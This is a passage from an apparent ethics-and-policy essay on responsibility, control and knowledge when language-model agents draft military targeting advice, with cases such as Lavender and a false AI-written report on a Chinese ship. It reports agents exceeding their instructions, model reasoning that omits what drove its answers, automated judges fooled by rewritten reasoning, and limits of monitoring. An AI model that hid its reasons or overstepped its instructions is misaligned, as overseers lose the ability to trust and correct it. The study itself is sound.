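Models can also handle some parts of a single military problem better than others. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark based on military doctrine, found models more reliable at picking out facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at resolving ambiguity or judging proportionality (whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive). Ranking threats involves all of these, so a model that scores well at spotting armed men could still be poor at judging which of them endanger the convoy.

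*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes supporters of military foundation models for treating gains on general benchmarks as better evidence than field tests. The criticism is fair when the benchmark has little to do with the job. But general ability can still be relevant, since a model that reads long documents more accurately will probably also make fewer mistakes with patrol reports, though it is hard to say how many fewer.

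Testers could cover many more tasks if they used other models to grade the agents' work. On software tasks, some of these automated judges are nearly as reliable as human ones. But Richard and colleagues report that no judge did well on every type of task in the first benchmark to check such judges against expert ratings of agents' work. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Testers may therefore find automated judges useful for picking out runs that a person should examine, but they cannot yet rely on them to confirm that the rest are sound.

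Outside the armed forces, commercial agents have already exceeded their instructions and caused damage that their users had not anticipated.

### Software limits and human approval

Software can restore part of the bound. A checking program between the model and its tools can block any request that breaks a written rule. The rules might allow the convoy agent to read databases but not to move drones, limit its list to ten objects within five kilometres of the route, exclude everything on the no-strike list, and require its memory to be erased at midnight. The officer could then state the limits on the agent's area, tools, output and duration almost as precisely as she could for the radar weapon. Richard and colleagues think testers will be able to support narrow claims like these once the methods mature. Some methods guarantee only that the agent will obey a rule with at least a stated probability,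 but no one can offer more than that for the weapon either.

These rules limit what the agent may do, but they don't ensure that what it writes is true. A paragraph that wrongly describes a van as an enemy scout still follows the rules, because it is short and concerns an object within five kilometres of the route. An agent that gives advice can make all of its most dangerous errors without breaking the rules.

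The officer could also narrow the task by asking only for known air-defence sites within range of the route. Testers could then count the missing and false entries, and the premise would hold about as well as it does for an object recogniser. But she wanted the agent to warn her of dangers that nobody had thought to list, and it could no longer do that.

Makers of self-driving cars declare the weather, road types and speeds for which a car is suitable, and test it on a sample of situations from that range. Richard and colleagues suggest that armed forces could do the same for an agent's missions, but warn that a battlefield is much harder to describe in advance than a road, partly because an enemy is trying to deceive the system.

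Another reply is that the agent cannot kill anyone because a human approves each strike. Approval does restrict attacks to targets an officer has accepted. Whether it amounts to control is a separate question, but it does not supply the missing error rate. If 5 per cent of the agent's entries are wrong and the officer catches four in five of those errors, 1 per cent of the entries lead to wrongful strikes. If she catches only one in five, 4 per cent do. To bound the risk, testers would have to measure the officer and the agent together, and she may check less carefully after a month in which the agent has always been right.

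Approval also doesn't catch omissions, because if the agent leaves a real ambush off the list, nobody is asked to approve leaving it off. Davidovic argues that the agent makes too many choices too quickly for a person to monitor it as it works. The monitor would have to be another AI system, which would need to interpret the evidence itself and would have its own unknown error rate.

### Human staffs are open-ended too

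When a commander tells a captain to find threats to a convoy, nobody can state the captain's error rate. The captain can read anything and ask anyone, and may misunderstand the order, yet commanders rely on captains every day without anyone seeing a responsibility gap. Himmelreich compares autonomous weapons to subordinates and quotes a US Army regulation that "commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". Robillard makes a similar point by comparing software to an office full of workers.

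This reply shows that responsibility does not always require the bounded-envelope premise to hold. A commander can be fully answerable for a decision based on the work of people whose mistakes she could not have listed in advance.

However, the captain is also answerable. If he wrote that the van was an enemy scout, an investigator can ask him why, and can blame him if he never looked at the video. When an agent writes the same paragraph, the commander's responsibility is unchanged, but nobody has taken over the captain's. The officer who typed the instruction may be answerable for using the agent, but she did not make the inference about the van. This fits Himmelreich's own definition of a gap, since the captain would have been responsible for the paragraph had he written it. With human staffs, the bound matters less because each person in the chain can answer for part of the work.

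Commanders also know roughly how a captain might fail, because they know that tired people skip pages and they have seen this captain at work. A captain who can rank threats to a convoy can usually rank threats to a field hospital, because both tasks draw on the same training and common sense. A language model's success at one task is weaker evidence that it will succeed at the next, as the nuclear results suggest. This difference may shrink as models improve and officers gain experience with them.

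The comparison with staffs does suggest a weaker premise that would support part of Simpson and Müller's argument. Their first condition requires only comparing two risks, and we can sometimes tell which is lower without knowing either exactly. Suppose testers gave human staffs and agents the same 500 past convoys, and the agents' lists contained fewer civilians and missed fewer ambushes. The commander would then have a good reason to use the agent on a similar convoy, even though she couldn't say everything it might do, and she could give that reason to the farm workers' families. The reason wouldn't apply if she had used the agent for something quite different.

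### Blame for using an unbounded system

An agent's open-endedness may make it easier to find someone responsible. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, argues that if a weapon's effects are unpredictable, the politicians and commanders who knew or should have known this are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results from their decision to deploy it. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. On this view, there is no gap in moral responsibility, though there may be one in legal responsibility.

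Simpson and Müller's example of the learner driver sent out alone supports him. If the commander approved strikes based on the agent's list with no evidence that the agent could tell scouts from farm workers, most people would rightly blame her.

But using an unbounded system isn't always wrong. Suppose the staff have one hour, enemy drones destroyed the last two convoys, and nobody can read the intercepts in time without the agent. A reasonable commander might use it while admitting that she doesn't know how often it errs. If she checks what she can and the van is still hit, she has an adequate excuse, and she is answerable for the harm but not blameworthy. Miller says that whether unpredictability is acceptable depends on its degree, the weapon's force and reach, whether civilians are near, and what is at stake. Most of these are limits that make up an envelope. To judge whether the risk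 was worth taking, we again need some idea of how large it was.

Responsibility also depends on who knew about a tool's flaws. A captain whose service has issued her an approved tool may reasonably assume that somebody tested it for work like hers. If nobody did, the fault lies mainly with those who authorised it, provided they could have discovered the problem. A general warning that "outputs may contain errors" should not transfer the blame to her, because she cannot use it to tell a safe request from a dangerous one.

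This reply is still the strongest of the four, but it changes the purpose of the no-gap argument. Its proponents mostly wanted to show that worries about responsibility are no reason to reject autonomous weapons. If someone is always to blame because nobody should have used an unbounded system for this purpose, then responsibility is a reason not to use one, which is close to Sparrow's conclusion. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) accepts a similar result for weapons. He would prohibit those that no human supervises, and thinks that some supervised ones may be acceptable under restrictive conditions.

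### Extending a user's will or replacing it

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends weapons that nobody can override once launched, and explains more fully than most how their users control them. His example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent user therefore keeps it away from building sites, or uses it near farms only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their machines. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending", because the user decides what to destroy and the weapon carries out her intention. If it still hits a bulldozer, she took a risk that she understood, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing.

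Wood comes close to stating the bounded-envelope premise. He writes that a user has control as long as she knows the system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will bring about and can set limits that narrow the possibilities. He adds in his notes that programs should not be open-ended, that responsible use requires narrow limits on area and time, and that his argument excludes systems that learn in the field. The convoy agent's task is open-ended, and if the agent keeps a memory between convoys, it may also count as a system that learns in the field.

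The second category in Wood's distinction is "will-offloading" systems, to which people hand over their own judgement. His main example is AI decision support. This reverses the usual ranking of dangers, since a program that only makes recommendations may leave its user with less control than a weapon that kills unsupervised. The weapon's user has to think about targets, bystanders and limits before launching it, because she can't change them afterwards. With decision support, the user starts thinking after she has seen the machine's answer. If she simply defers to it, Wood argues, she isn't meaningfully controlling anything, even though she makes every decision to strike.

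Wood grants that not all decision support works this way, and the distinction applies better to how people use a product than to the product itself. An officer who writes her own list of threats and then asks the agent what she has missed is still using her own judgement. Another officer with the same software hands over her judgement if she forwards the agent's top three threats to the commander before reading the rest.

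He also considers the objection that senior officers who set the parameters of a decision-support system do the same thing as a weapon's user. He answers that a weapon's user has to think through the whole engagement beforehand, whereas the people who act on a system's recommendations do not. This is often true, but it depends on the headquarters. A commander who has defined in writing what counts as a threat, which objects are off limits and how much evidence a strike requires has already done much of that thinking.

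Davidovic is less willing to make exceptions. She argues that when agents fuse battlefield data, their interpretations and intermediate goals separate the result so far from anyone's intention that neither the developers' nor the commander's intent can adequately explain it. In her view, human judgement during development and testing is then too remote to count. This seems too strong for the strike on the van. The commander's wish to protect the convoy and her approval of the list explain much of what happened. They don't explain why this van was on the list, which may be the most important question to the farm workers' families.

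The careful officer's method does not settle the question either. By writing her own list first, she keeps her judgement and may notice when the agent's answer is odd. But if the agent names a van she overlooked and gives a plausible reason, she still doesn't know how often it is wrong about vans.

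## Control: what a commander decides when the system supplies the options

An officer who approves every target seems to have more control over an attack than one who launches an autonomous weapon, because she sees each target before anyone fires and can refuse it. The officer who launches the weapon learns afterwards what it hit. Armed forces rely on this difference when they defend their use of AI. Harding's *AI at war in Iran* reports that Admiral Cooper said during the war that a human always decides "what to strike, what not to strike, and when to strike".

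Like Wood, Summers (2026) reverses the contrast. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that AI in targeting changes how people reach a decision, whereas a fire-and-forget missile only carries one out. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough for control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

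The two officers control different things. The one who approves targets decides only what happens to the targets the software has put on her list. Cooper's phrase "what not to strike" covers a target she turns down, but not a target or a safer plan that the software left out. Software can also shape her choice by ranking the options, making one of them the default, and producing them faster than she can check them.

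### The plan that never appeared

Suppose a commander has to put an enemy communications centre out of action by 6 a.m. Her planning system shows her three plans with 6, 8 and 12 expected civilian deaths (the average if her forces carried out the same plan many times). The plans are otherwise equally good, so she picks the one with 6. The system doesn't show her a fourth plan, which her forces could also carry out. It would strike at 4 a.m., when the workshops next door are empty, with 1 expected death.

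The result tracks her order, so she has robust tracking control over the attack in Himmelreich's sense. But five of the six expected deaths are due to the omission, because she would have picked the fourth plan if she had seen it. Her own care made less difference. A random choice among the three plans would cause about 8.7 expected deaths on average, so choosing well prevented about 2.7, roughly half as many as the omission added.

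The commander had the authority and the aircraft to order the 4 a.m. attack, but she could not choose it because neither she nor anyone around her had thought of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that being "in the loop" does not give a person control if she lacks the information or the options to influence what happens.

This does not reduce her responsibility from six deaths to one. She knowingly accepted six, and she has to explain why the communications centre was worth them. She will say in part that she took the least harmful plan available. That is false, and whether she is to blame for the mistake depends on whether she should have looked beyond the options the system supplied.

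Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a case from moral philosophy in which a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner for execution, and threatens to shoot all of them if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility for the death to the captain, because he designed Jim's choice. The commander is better placed than Jim, since she can usually ask for other options. But there may be nobody who designed her choice as the captain designed Jim's. If a staff officer limited the system to attacks before 2 a.m., he narrowed the choice and can explain why. If the system produced the 4 a.m. plan but discarded it because its designers gave speed a high weight, they narrowed the choice, perhaps without imagining a case like this. If the language model never generated the plan, nobody narrowed the choice, and the only decision left to explain is the decision to rely on the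 system.

The commander may have neglected to check her planning system before the operation. Van den Hoven holds that a pilot should check before take-off, or have someone check for him, whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. He may rely on engineers and inspectors for most of this, and if they fail him, they are responsible. Similarly, the commander should find out beforehand whether her system tends to show the least harmful plans. If she could have asked and didn't, she is answerable for treating the options it showed as complete. The designers have a duty not to make her question impossible to answer.

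Human staffs filter options too. A commander with no computer might see three of the twenty plans her staff discussed, and one planner might have dropped the 4 a.m. attack because the pilots would be tired. She can ask that planner for his reasons, and a colleague who liked the plan may mention it to her. Good planners also know things about her that she never wrote down, for example, that she would gladly wait a few hours to save five people.

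Software can find plans that a human staff would miss. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson expects the greatest benefits of AI planning to come from plans that no human would have proposed. In another headquarters, the software might list the 4 a.m. attack when the staff had missed it. A fair comparison would count the good plans that the staff and the software each missed, but the Air Force's published results count the valid plans that each produced.

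### Ranking and defaults

A ranking depends on what the designers told the system to maximise. Simpson's main example is AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a big one. A planning system built the same way would rank a plan with a 90 per cent chance of success and twelve expected civilian deaths above one with an 89 per cent chance and six expected deaths. Few commanders would agree with that ranking if someone showed them the trade-off, but they can't see it in a list that shows only the order of the plans.

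The order of the plans can influence the commander even if she reads every one. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, apply two findings from the psychology of judgement. One is anchoring, in which people's estimates stay close to the first figure they see. The plan with eight deaths looks like a reduction of a third if the plan with twelve is at the top, but it looks appalling if the plan with one is at the top. The other finding is that people judge from the information in front of them as if nothing were missing, which Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is". This makes omissions harder to notice than bad rankings, because the commander can compare the three plans on her screen with each other but has nothing to compare the whole list with.

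The options a system presents also influence which question a commander considers. In British targeting, according to Summers, the legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and the policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement, or make local people who supply an army with intelligence stop trusting it. If a system shows three ways to bomb a building, its user may spend her time comparing them and never consider whether to bomb it at all. A designer can guard against this by including the option not to attack.

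Some missile defences fire by default unless a supervisor stops them within a few seconds. Software that requires explicit approval has no default, but the organisation using it can in effect make approval the default. Amoroso and colleagues cite the argument that an operator who overrides the machine will be blamed if the override goes wrong, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the machine. If rejecting a target also requires a written justification while approving it takes one click, the operator has two reasons to approve that are unrelated to the target.

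Following a system's recommendation by default is sometimes right, but none of the reasons that justify it for airline pilots apply to a plan to attack a building. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems, and pilots have standing instructions to follow them in a split-second emergency unless, for example, the other pilot is obviously ignoring his own system. This is reasonable because the task is narrow, the systems in both aircraft coordinate with each other, and a pilot who stops to think may die.

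### How long each approval can take

If one person had approved all 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, working without a break, she would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people splitting the strikes and working the full 24 hours would have had about 29 minutes for each, or about 14 minutes if they had worked 12-hour shifts with ten on duty at a time.

These figures do not show how long anyone took. Analysts and lawyers vet many targets long before a war starts, so an approver may only need to confirm that nothing has changed. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 targets had been vetted this way and needed five minutes each, while the other 200 were new and needed an hour each. The work would take about 267 hours, which a force could finish in a day by keeping eleven or twelve people on duty at all times. A high strike rate is therefore compatible with careful approval if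 there are enough approvers. The danger is that there will be too few, because forces adopt these systems partly to do the same work with far fewer people.

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent from induced shortages of time. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target, so the people who must respond to a warning are inherently short of time. Even in that case, Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster detection by AI would help much, because people would need the extra minutes to check that the warning was real. A shortage is induced when superiors expect staff to keep up with the machine. A mobile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, but a warehouse will usually still be there hours later. If an officer has 86 seconds to consider a warehouse, someone chose that pace or failed to hire a second officer, and that person is answerable for how little the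 officer could check.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The best-known account of hurried approval comes from Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazines +972 and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. None of the reports describes Lavender as a language model, but the account is still evidence about how people approve a machine's suggestions under pressure.

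Abraham, quoted in Longreads (2024), writes that early in the war officers had sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to look at the raw intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

According to the same investigation, Lavender made what the army regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases, so about 100 of every 1,000 people it marked would be wrong. Checking for a man's name or voice catches a wrong entry only if the person is a woman, so a male relative or neighbour of a militant would pass. If the account is accurate, the officer could refuse any of the 100 wrong entries but had almost no information to help him find them, and spending two minutes on the same check instead of 20 seconds would not have helped much.

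Amoroso and colleagues also draw on an earlier +972 investigation from 2023, in which an anonymous source described the army's targeting division as "like a factory". Automation had raised its output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and the source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. A reviewer in that position has little time because of his superiors' orders, and he also has a personal reason to approve targets.

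The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. According to The Washington Times (2024), it said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It described Lavender as a database. The IDF told the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. Analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that a target meets the legal definitions, according to the statement quoted in The Conversation.

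The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) calls them at least partly consistent and says the issue is what happens after the machine's initial analysis. An army can require an independent examination even as its officers spend 20 seconds on it. Outsiders cannot determine how often this happened, because nobody can fully check the claims without access to the army's systems, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, told Harding that he would expect more human involvement than this from American forces in Iran.

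### An operator who holds down a button

Simpson, who wrote the argument about tolerance levels with Müller, imagines a more extreme case. A system defends against a swarm of explosive drones and can hit 1,000 targets less than 500 metres away within five seconds. It fires only while an operator holds down a button, so she is in the loop and approves every shot, but she has an average of five thousandths of a second for each target.

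If one of the 1,000 objects is a friendly aircraft, Simpson thinks it highly dubious that she has the kind of responsibility for hitting it that would make her liable. She may still be responsible under the regulations, and he describes this as a divergence between responsibility in law and in fact. He also calls the arrangement exploitative because it would let the armed forces punish an individual and avoid responsibility themselves.

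The operator seems to control whether the system fires at all, but not which objects it hits, and asking her to approve each shot has added nothing to that control. The officer who launches the radar-hunting weapon doesn't choose what it hits either, but he had time to study the area and could have called off the mission. The operator is worse off because, if she released the button, she would probably be letting the drones hit her own unit.

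Simpson believes that a commander can lose responsibility in a similar way even when she has plenty of time. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was one it estimated a human would choose only once in 10,000 times. The move baffled expert commentators, and one match judge said he first thought it was bad, but it probably won the game. A planning system might similarly recommend sending a tank into streets where armies normally send infantry. The commander cannot assess this plan by the accepted principles of her profession, because it contradicts them. She can judge it only by how reliable the system is in general, which other people were responsible for establishing. Simpson concludes that as long as she uses the system as instructed, she is not to blame for the result and earns no praise if the plan works. He extends this to unsurprising recommendations too.

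The conclusion is too strong for most planning. A commander with an hour to spare can ask what would have to be true for the tank to succeed, learn that the plan assumes there are no enemy infantry in the town, and send a drone to look. Simpson also notes that a surprising plan usually moves risk from some people to others. A record of winning battles does not show that the new distribution of risk is acceptable, and the commander can judge whether it is without understanding how the system reached its answer. His argument also holds only if someone has established how reliable the system is at this kind of task, which is often impossible for an open-ended agent.

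His worry about exploitation applies more widely. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies accidents in which blame fell on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no instrument that directly showed the level of cooling water, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the designers had built a control room that misled its users and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

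Like the commander with three plans, the operators chose sensibly given what the display showed them. Elish acknowledges that their actions made the accident worse, but she studies how people come to perceive blame, not who is legally liable. She contrasts their case with that of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians largely escaped blame, partly because months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software before the press reported it. After a bad strike, the name on the approval is the easiest fact to find, so investigators who stop there will probably blame the approver, whether or not that person deserves it.

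### Meaningful human control over advice

Diplomats and campaigners say people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define the term precisely and set two necessary conditions for it.

Their tracking condition, which differs from Himmelreich's robust tracking control, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They illustrate it with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. The classifier had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

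The condition suggests a test for the menu of three plans. The commander cares about civilian deaths, so a system that tracks her reasons should offer her different plans than it would offer someone who cares only about speed. Staff could run the system once with each priority and compare the results. If it returns the same three plans both times, her concern for civilians affected only her choice among them.

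The condition does not specify whose reasons the system must track. If a minister has ruled that no attack may begin after 2 a.m., a system that hides the 4 a.m. plan from the commander is tracking the minister's reasons. On this theory, the system may be under meaningful human control even though the commander does not control which options it presents. This result is sensible provided the minister knows that the rule has this effect and is willing to answer for it.

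The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that the same person understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when programmers know a system's limits but think commanders will answer for its use, while commanders accept that they will answer for it but overestimate what the system can do. In their view, this leaves a responsibility gap. The same could easily happen with menus of options if the engineers know that the model often misses unconventional plans and the commander assumes it has considered them all.

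Amoroso and colleagues explicitly extend meaningful human control to decision support. They start from the International Committee of the Red Cross's call for limits on how long, how widely and on what scale an autonomous weapon operates. Because advice can harm people only by shaping what its users believe, they replace these limits with four requirements. A decision-maker must be able to check whether the system's perception of the world is accurate, form a considered judgement about its recommendations, assess the likely effects of acting on them, and filter what it offers.

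These are good requirements, but the commander in the example could meet all four and still never see the plan that the system left out. The three plans might describe the building accurately and estimate the deaths correctly, and she might think hard about each before choosing. The requirements cover only what the system presents. There should be a fifth requirement that decision-makers can find out what kinds of options the system considered and can obtain others.

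In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) argues that discussions of control focus too much on the last step. A human in the loop can have no real influence if earlier stages, such as preparing the data, have already shaped the outcome. She prefers to speak of agency, the capacity to make choices and act, which she describes as distributed between people and machines. It arises from their interaction, so people will have more of it in some headquarters and machines will have more in others. Several systems may also feed one another, so that a mistaken label on a photograph becomes a database entry, then an assumption in a plan, and finally a reason why a safer plan looks impossible.

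This describes a modern headquarters better than the picture of one officer and one screen, and it explains why investigators may not find a single moment when someone lost the 4 a.m. plan. It is less helpful on responsibility. Software may help produce a decision but cannot answer for it, so the people involved still have to divide that responsibility among themselves. Bode recommends that armed forces map where in their work people still make real choices. She suggests that they might accept a large role for machines in processing data but be more cautious about letting them nominate targets. Choosing which plans a commander will see calls for the same caution as nominating targets.

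### Recovering the missing options

The simplest remedy is to show commanders the rejected plan with the fewest expected civilian deaths and the rule that excluded it, since a list of all 300 rejected plans would be useless. A commander who saw that a plan with one expected death was excluded for starting two hours after the permitted time could ask for an exception. If she refused to wait, she would be choosing six expected deaths over one and would have to justify it. This works only for plans that the system generated.

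Staff can look for options the system left out by changing the request. For example, they can take a minute to ask for the least harmful plan regardless of timing. If a better plan appears, the first list was incomplete, but if none does, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

Independent human planning offers more protection, because people and models probably miss different things. If human planners would think of the 4 a.m. attack three times in ten, adding their best plan to the options would cut the expected deaths from 6 to 4.5. They should write it before they see the machine's plans, to avoid anchoring. People needed 19 minutes for a plan in the Air Force's third experiment, which would be feasible for a deliberate attack on a building but not for an approver with 86 seconds. A force whose planners only edit machine drafts may also eventually have nobody who can write a good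 plan from scratch. Elish cites research showing that people's abilities decline when automation takes over a task.

Amoroso and colleagues propose designing systems to slow people down at the most serious decisions, assigning responsibilities clearly, and training officers to be sceptical of the output. Slowing down makes sense when the time pressure is artificial, but it would be dangerous against incoming missiles. A compulsory pause also does not make anyone think, as the Lavender reviewers' check that targets were male suggests. If approvers had to record which piece of original evidence they examined, they would find it harder to approve without looking at any.

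Armed forces could use an exercise to measure whether any of this works. The organisers could secretly remove the best plan from some of the menus and count how often commanders notice that something is missing, ask for more options or send the staff back to think again. They could repeat the exercise with 86 seconds or 29 minutes for each decision, and with and without a human plan on the list.

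## Knowledge: what a commander can know about machine-drafted advice

A commander who has every useful option in front of her can still choose badly if she believes something false about one of them. In Himmelreich's case of the surrendering soldiers, the weapon wrongly classifies them as legitimate targets. The officer who launched it has no false belief about these men, because she doesn't know about them. When a language model drafts advice, its mistake can give the commander a false belief before she decides. The commander who approves the strike on the van believes it is scouting for the enemy, and her most natural excuse is that she didn't know it was carrying farm workers.

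### When ignorance excuses

Under the epistemic condition, ignorance excuses only people who had no reasonable way to know better. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith analyses cases in which ignorance does not excuse someone. In these cases, an earlier act or omission, which she calls the "benighting" act, leaves the person ignorant, and the person later does wrong without realising it.

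Suppose a lieutenant skips a briefing at which engineers explain that the agent often confuses two villages with similar names. A week later she approves a strike on the wrong village. Her mistake is sincere, but she is to blame for her ignorance because she skipped the briefing. If nobody had held a briefing, the omission would be someone else's, and she would have a much better excuse.

Gideon Rosen argued in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) that tracing blame like this can take many steps. If the lieutenant didn't realise that she ought to attend the briefing, we have to ask whether she was to blame for that ignorance too, and so on until we reach something she did knowing it was wrong. Rosen concluded that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame. Most people would still blame a man who never thought to check whether his gun was loaded. Rosen's argument also applies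 less strongly to officers than to most people, because armies teach officers that they must inform themselves before they use force.

Himmelreich largely sets this condition aside, but near the end of his paper he grants that someone could restore the argument for a responsibility gap by replacing the commander's lack of control with a lack of foresight. He doubts that this would work, because any commander can foresee mistakes, but he admits that his argument is not conclusive. The standard of foresight plausibly depends on a person's role as well as on the stakes, and he writes that working it out "merits a paper of its own".

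It is easy to foresee that some mistake is possible, but an excuse usually concerns a particular mistake. Every driver knows that brakes can fail, but that doesn't mean a driver should have known hers would fail today. Whether the convoy commander should have known about the van depends on what exactly she didn't know and what she could have done to find out.

### Facts, reasons and reliability

The commander may not have known the facts about the target, the basis of the recommendation, or how reliable the system is in this kind of case, and language models change what she can know about each.

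Commanders have always received false facts, including stale ones like the database entry reported in the Minab case. When there is no information about a van's owner, a conventional database will usually show an empty field, but a language model may name an owner anyway. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes such errors partly to training and tests that reward a lucky guess more than answering "I don't know". On a test of short factual questions, the company's o4-mini model answered almost everything and was wrong 75 per cent of the time. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got about as many right, but it declined to answer 52 per cent of the questions and was wrong on 26 per cent. The questions were deliberately hard, and a model with access to good records should do much better. Even so, the comparison shows that two models can get about as many questions right and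 still differ greatly in how often they give users false answers.

A false sentence is also harder to spot than a wrong label on a picture. If an agent falsely writes that a van passed a checkpoint twice on Tuesday, only someone who watches the video will find the error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that AI errors now often appear as "plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures".

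A commander can ask a human captain for the reasons behind a recommendation. A model will give reasons too, but these are more generated text and may leave out what determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

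A headquarters could easily run into the same problem, although quizzes differ from targeting and these models date from early 2025. Suppose the staff officer mentions in her request that she expects trouble from the north. The agent ranks a northern site first, citing vehicle tracks and an intercept but not her remark. She may then take the ranking as independent support for her guess.

Staff have better ways to find the basis for the ranking than asking the model. The surrounding software can log every document the agent opened, although a log doesn't show how much each document affected the ranking. Staff can also delete the officer's remark, or a single report, and run the request again to see whether the ranking changes. They would need to run each version several times, because the ranking may change by chance.

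Reliability is hardest for the commander to judge herself, because an agent's success at one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at the next. Published tests offer limited help. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested three models on military decisions, but states that its results do not directly predict real-world behaviour or the behaviour of models fine-tuned for military use. Half of the 30 actions in its scenario involved physical force, which may have made the models more aggressive.

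When an adviser has no track record, people tend to judge the advice by how it reads. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that, unlike most earlier automated advice, a language model's answer comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it seem more credible. Human advisers who write well have often thought carefully too, but fluency is a much less reliable sign of careful thought in software that writes equally well whether or not it has read the right report.

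### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board it and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

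*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's report that an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest into an AI chatbot. Drawing on both open sources and classified signals intelligence, the chatbot got the cargo wrong. The analyst went back to AI a second time to put this answer into the format of a standard intelligence report, and then sent the report out. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

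The account comes from four anonymous people, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built for the government. The published accounts do not explain what prompted the closer look. If procedure required it before any boarding, the safeguard worked, though very late, but if it happened only because one officer was suspicious, the next false report might get through.

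The officers who planned the boarding lacked all three kinds of knowledge. They were wrong about the cargo, apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified it, and so had no reason to ask how well chatbots read manifests. The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Officers would have questioned a chatbot's answer pasted into an email, but they are used to trusting a report in the standard format.

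The analyst has the weakest excuse. He or she knew where the claim about the cargo came from and could have checked it against the manifest or asked a specialist before sending it out. The officers who received the report can fairly say that someone else's act left them ignorant, but the high stakes limit that excuse. Before boarding a Chinese ship, one should ask what the claim about its cargo is based on, whoever or whatever wrote the report. Somebody did ask, and the error came to light in time to stop the operation.

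Three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate this incident and the Minab strike. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that no intelligence report goes out with AI-generated errors. No standard can ensure that, just as none has kept human errors out of intelligence. A more modest rule requiring reports to mark every claim a model produced and name the person who checked it would have helped here. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI output.

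### Experiments on reliance

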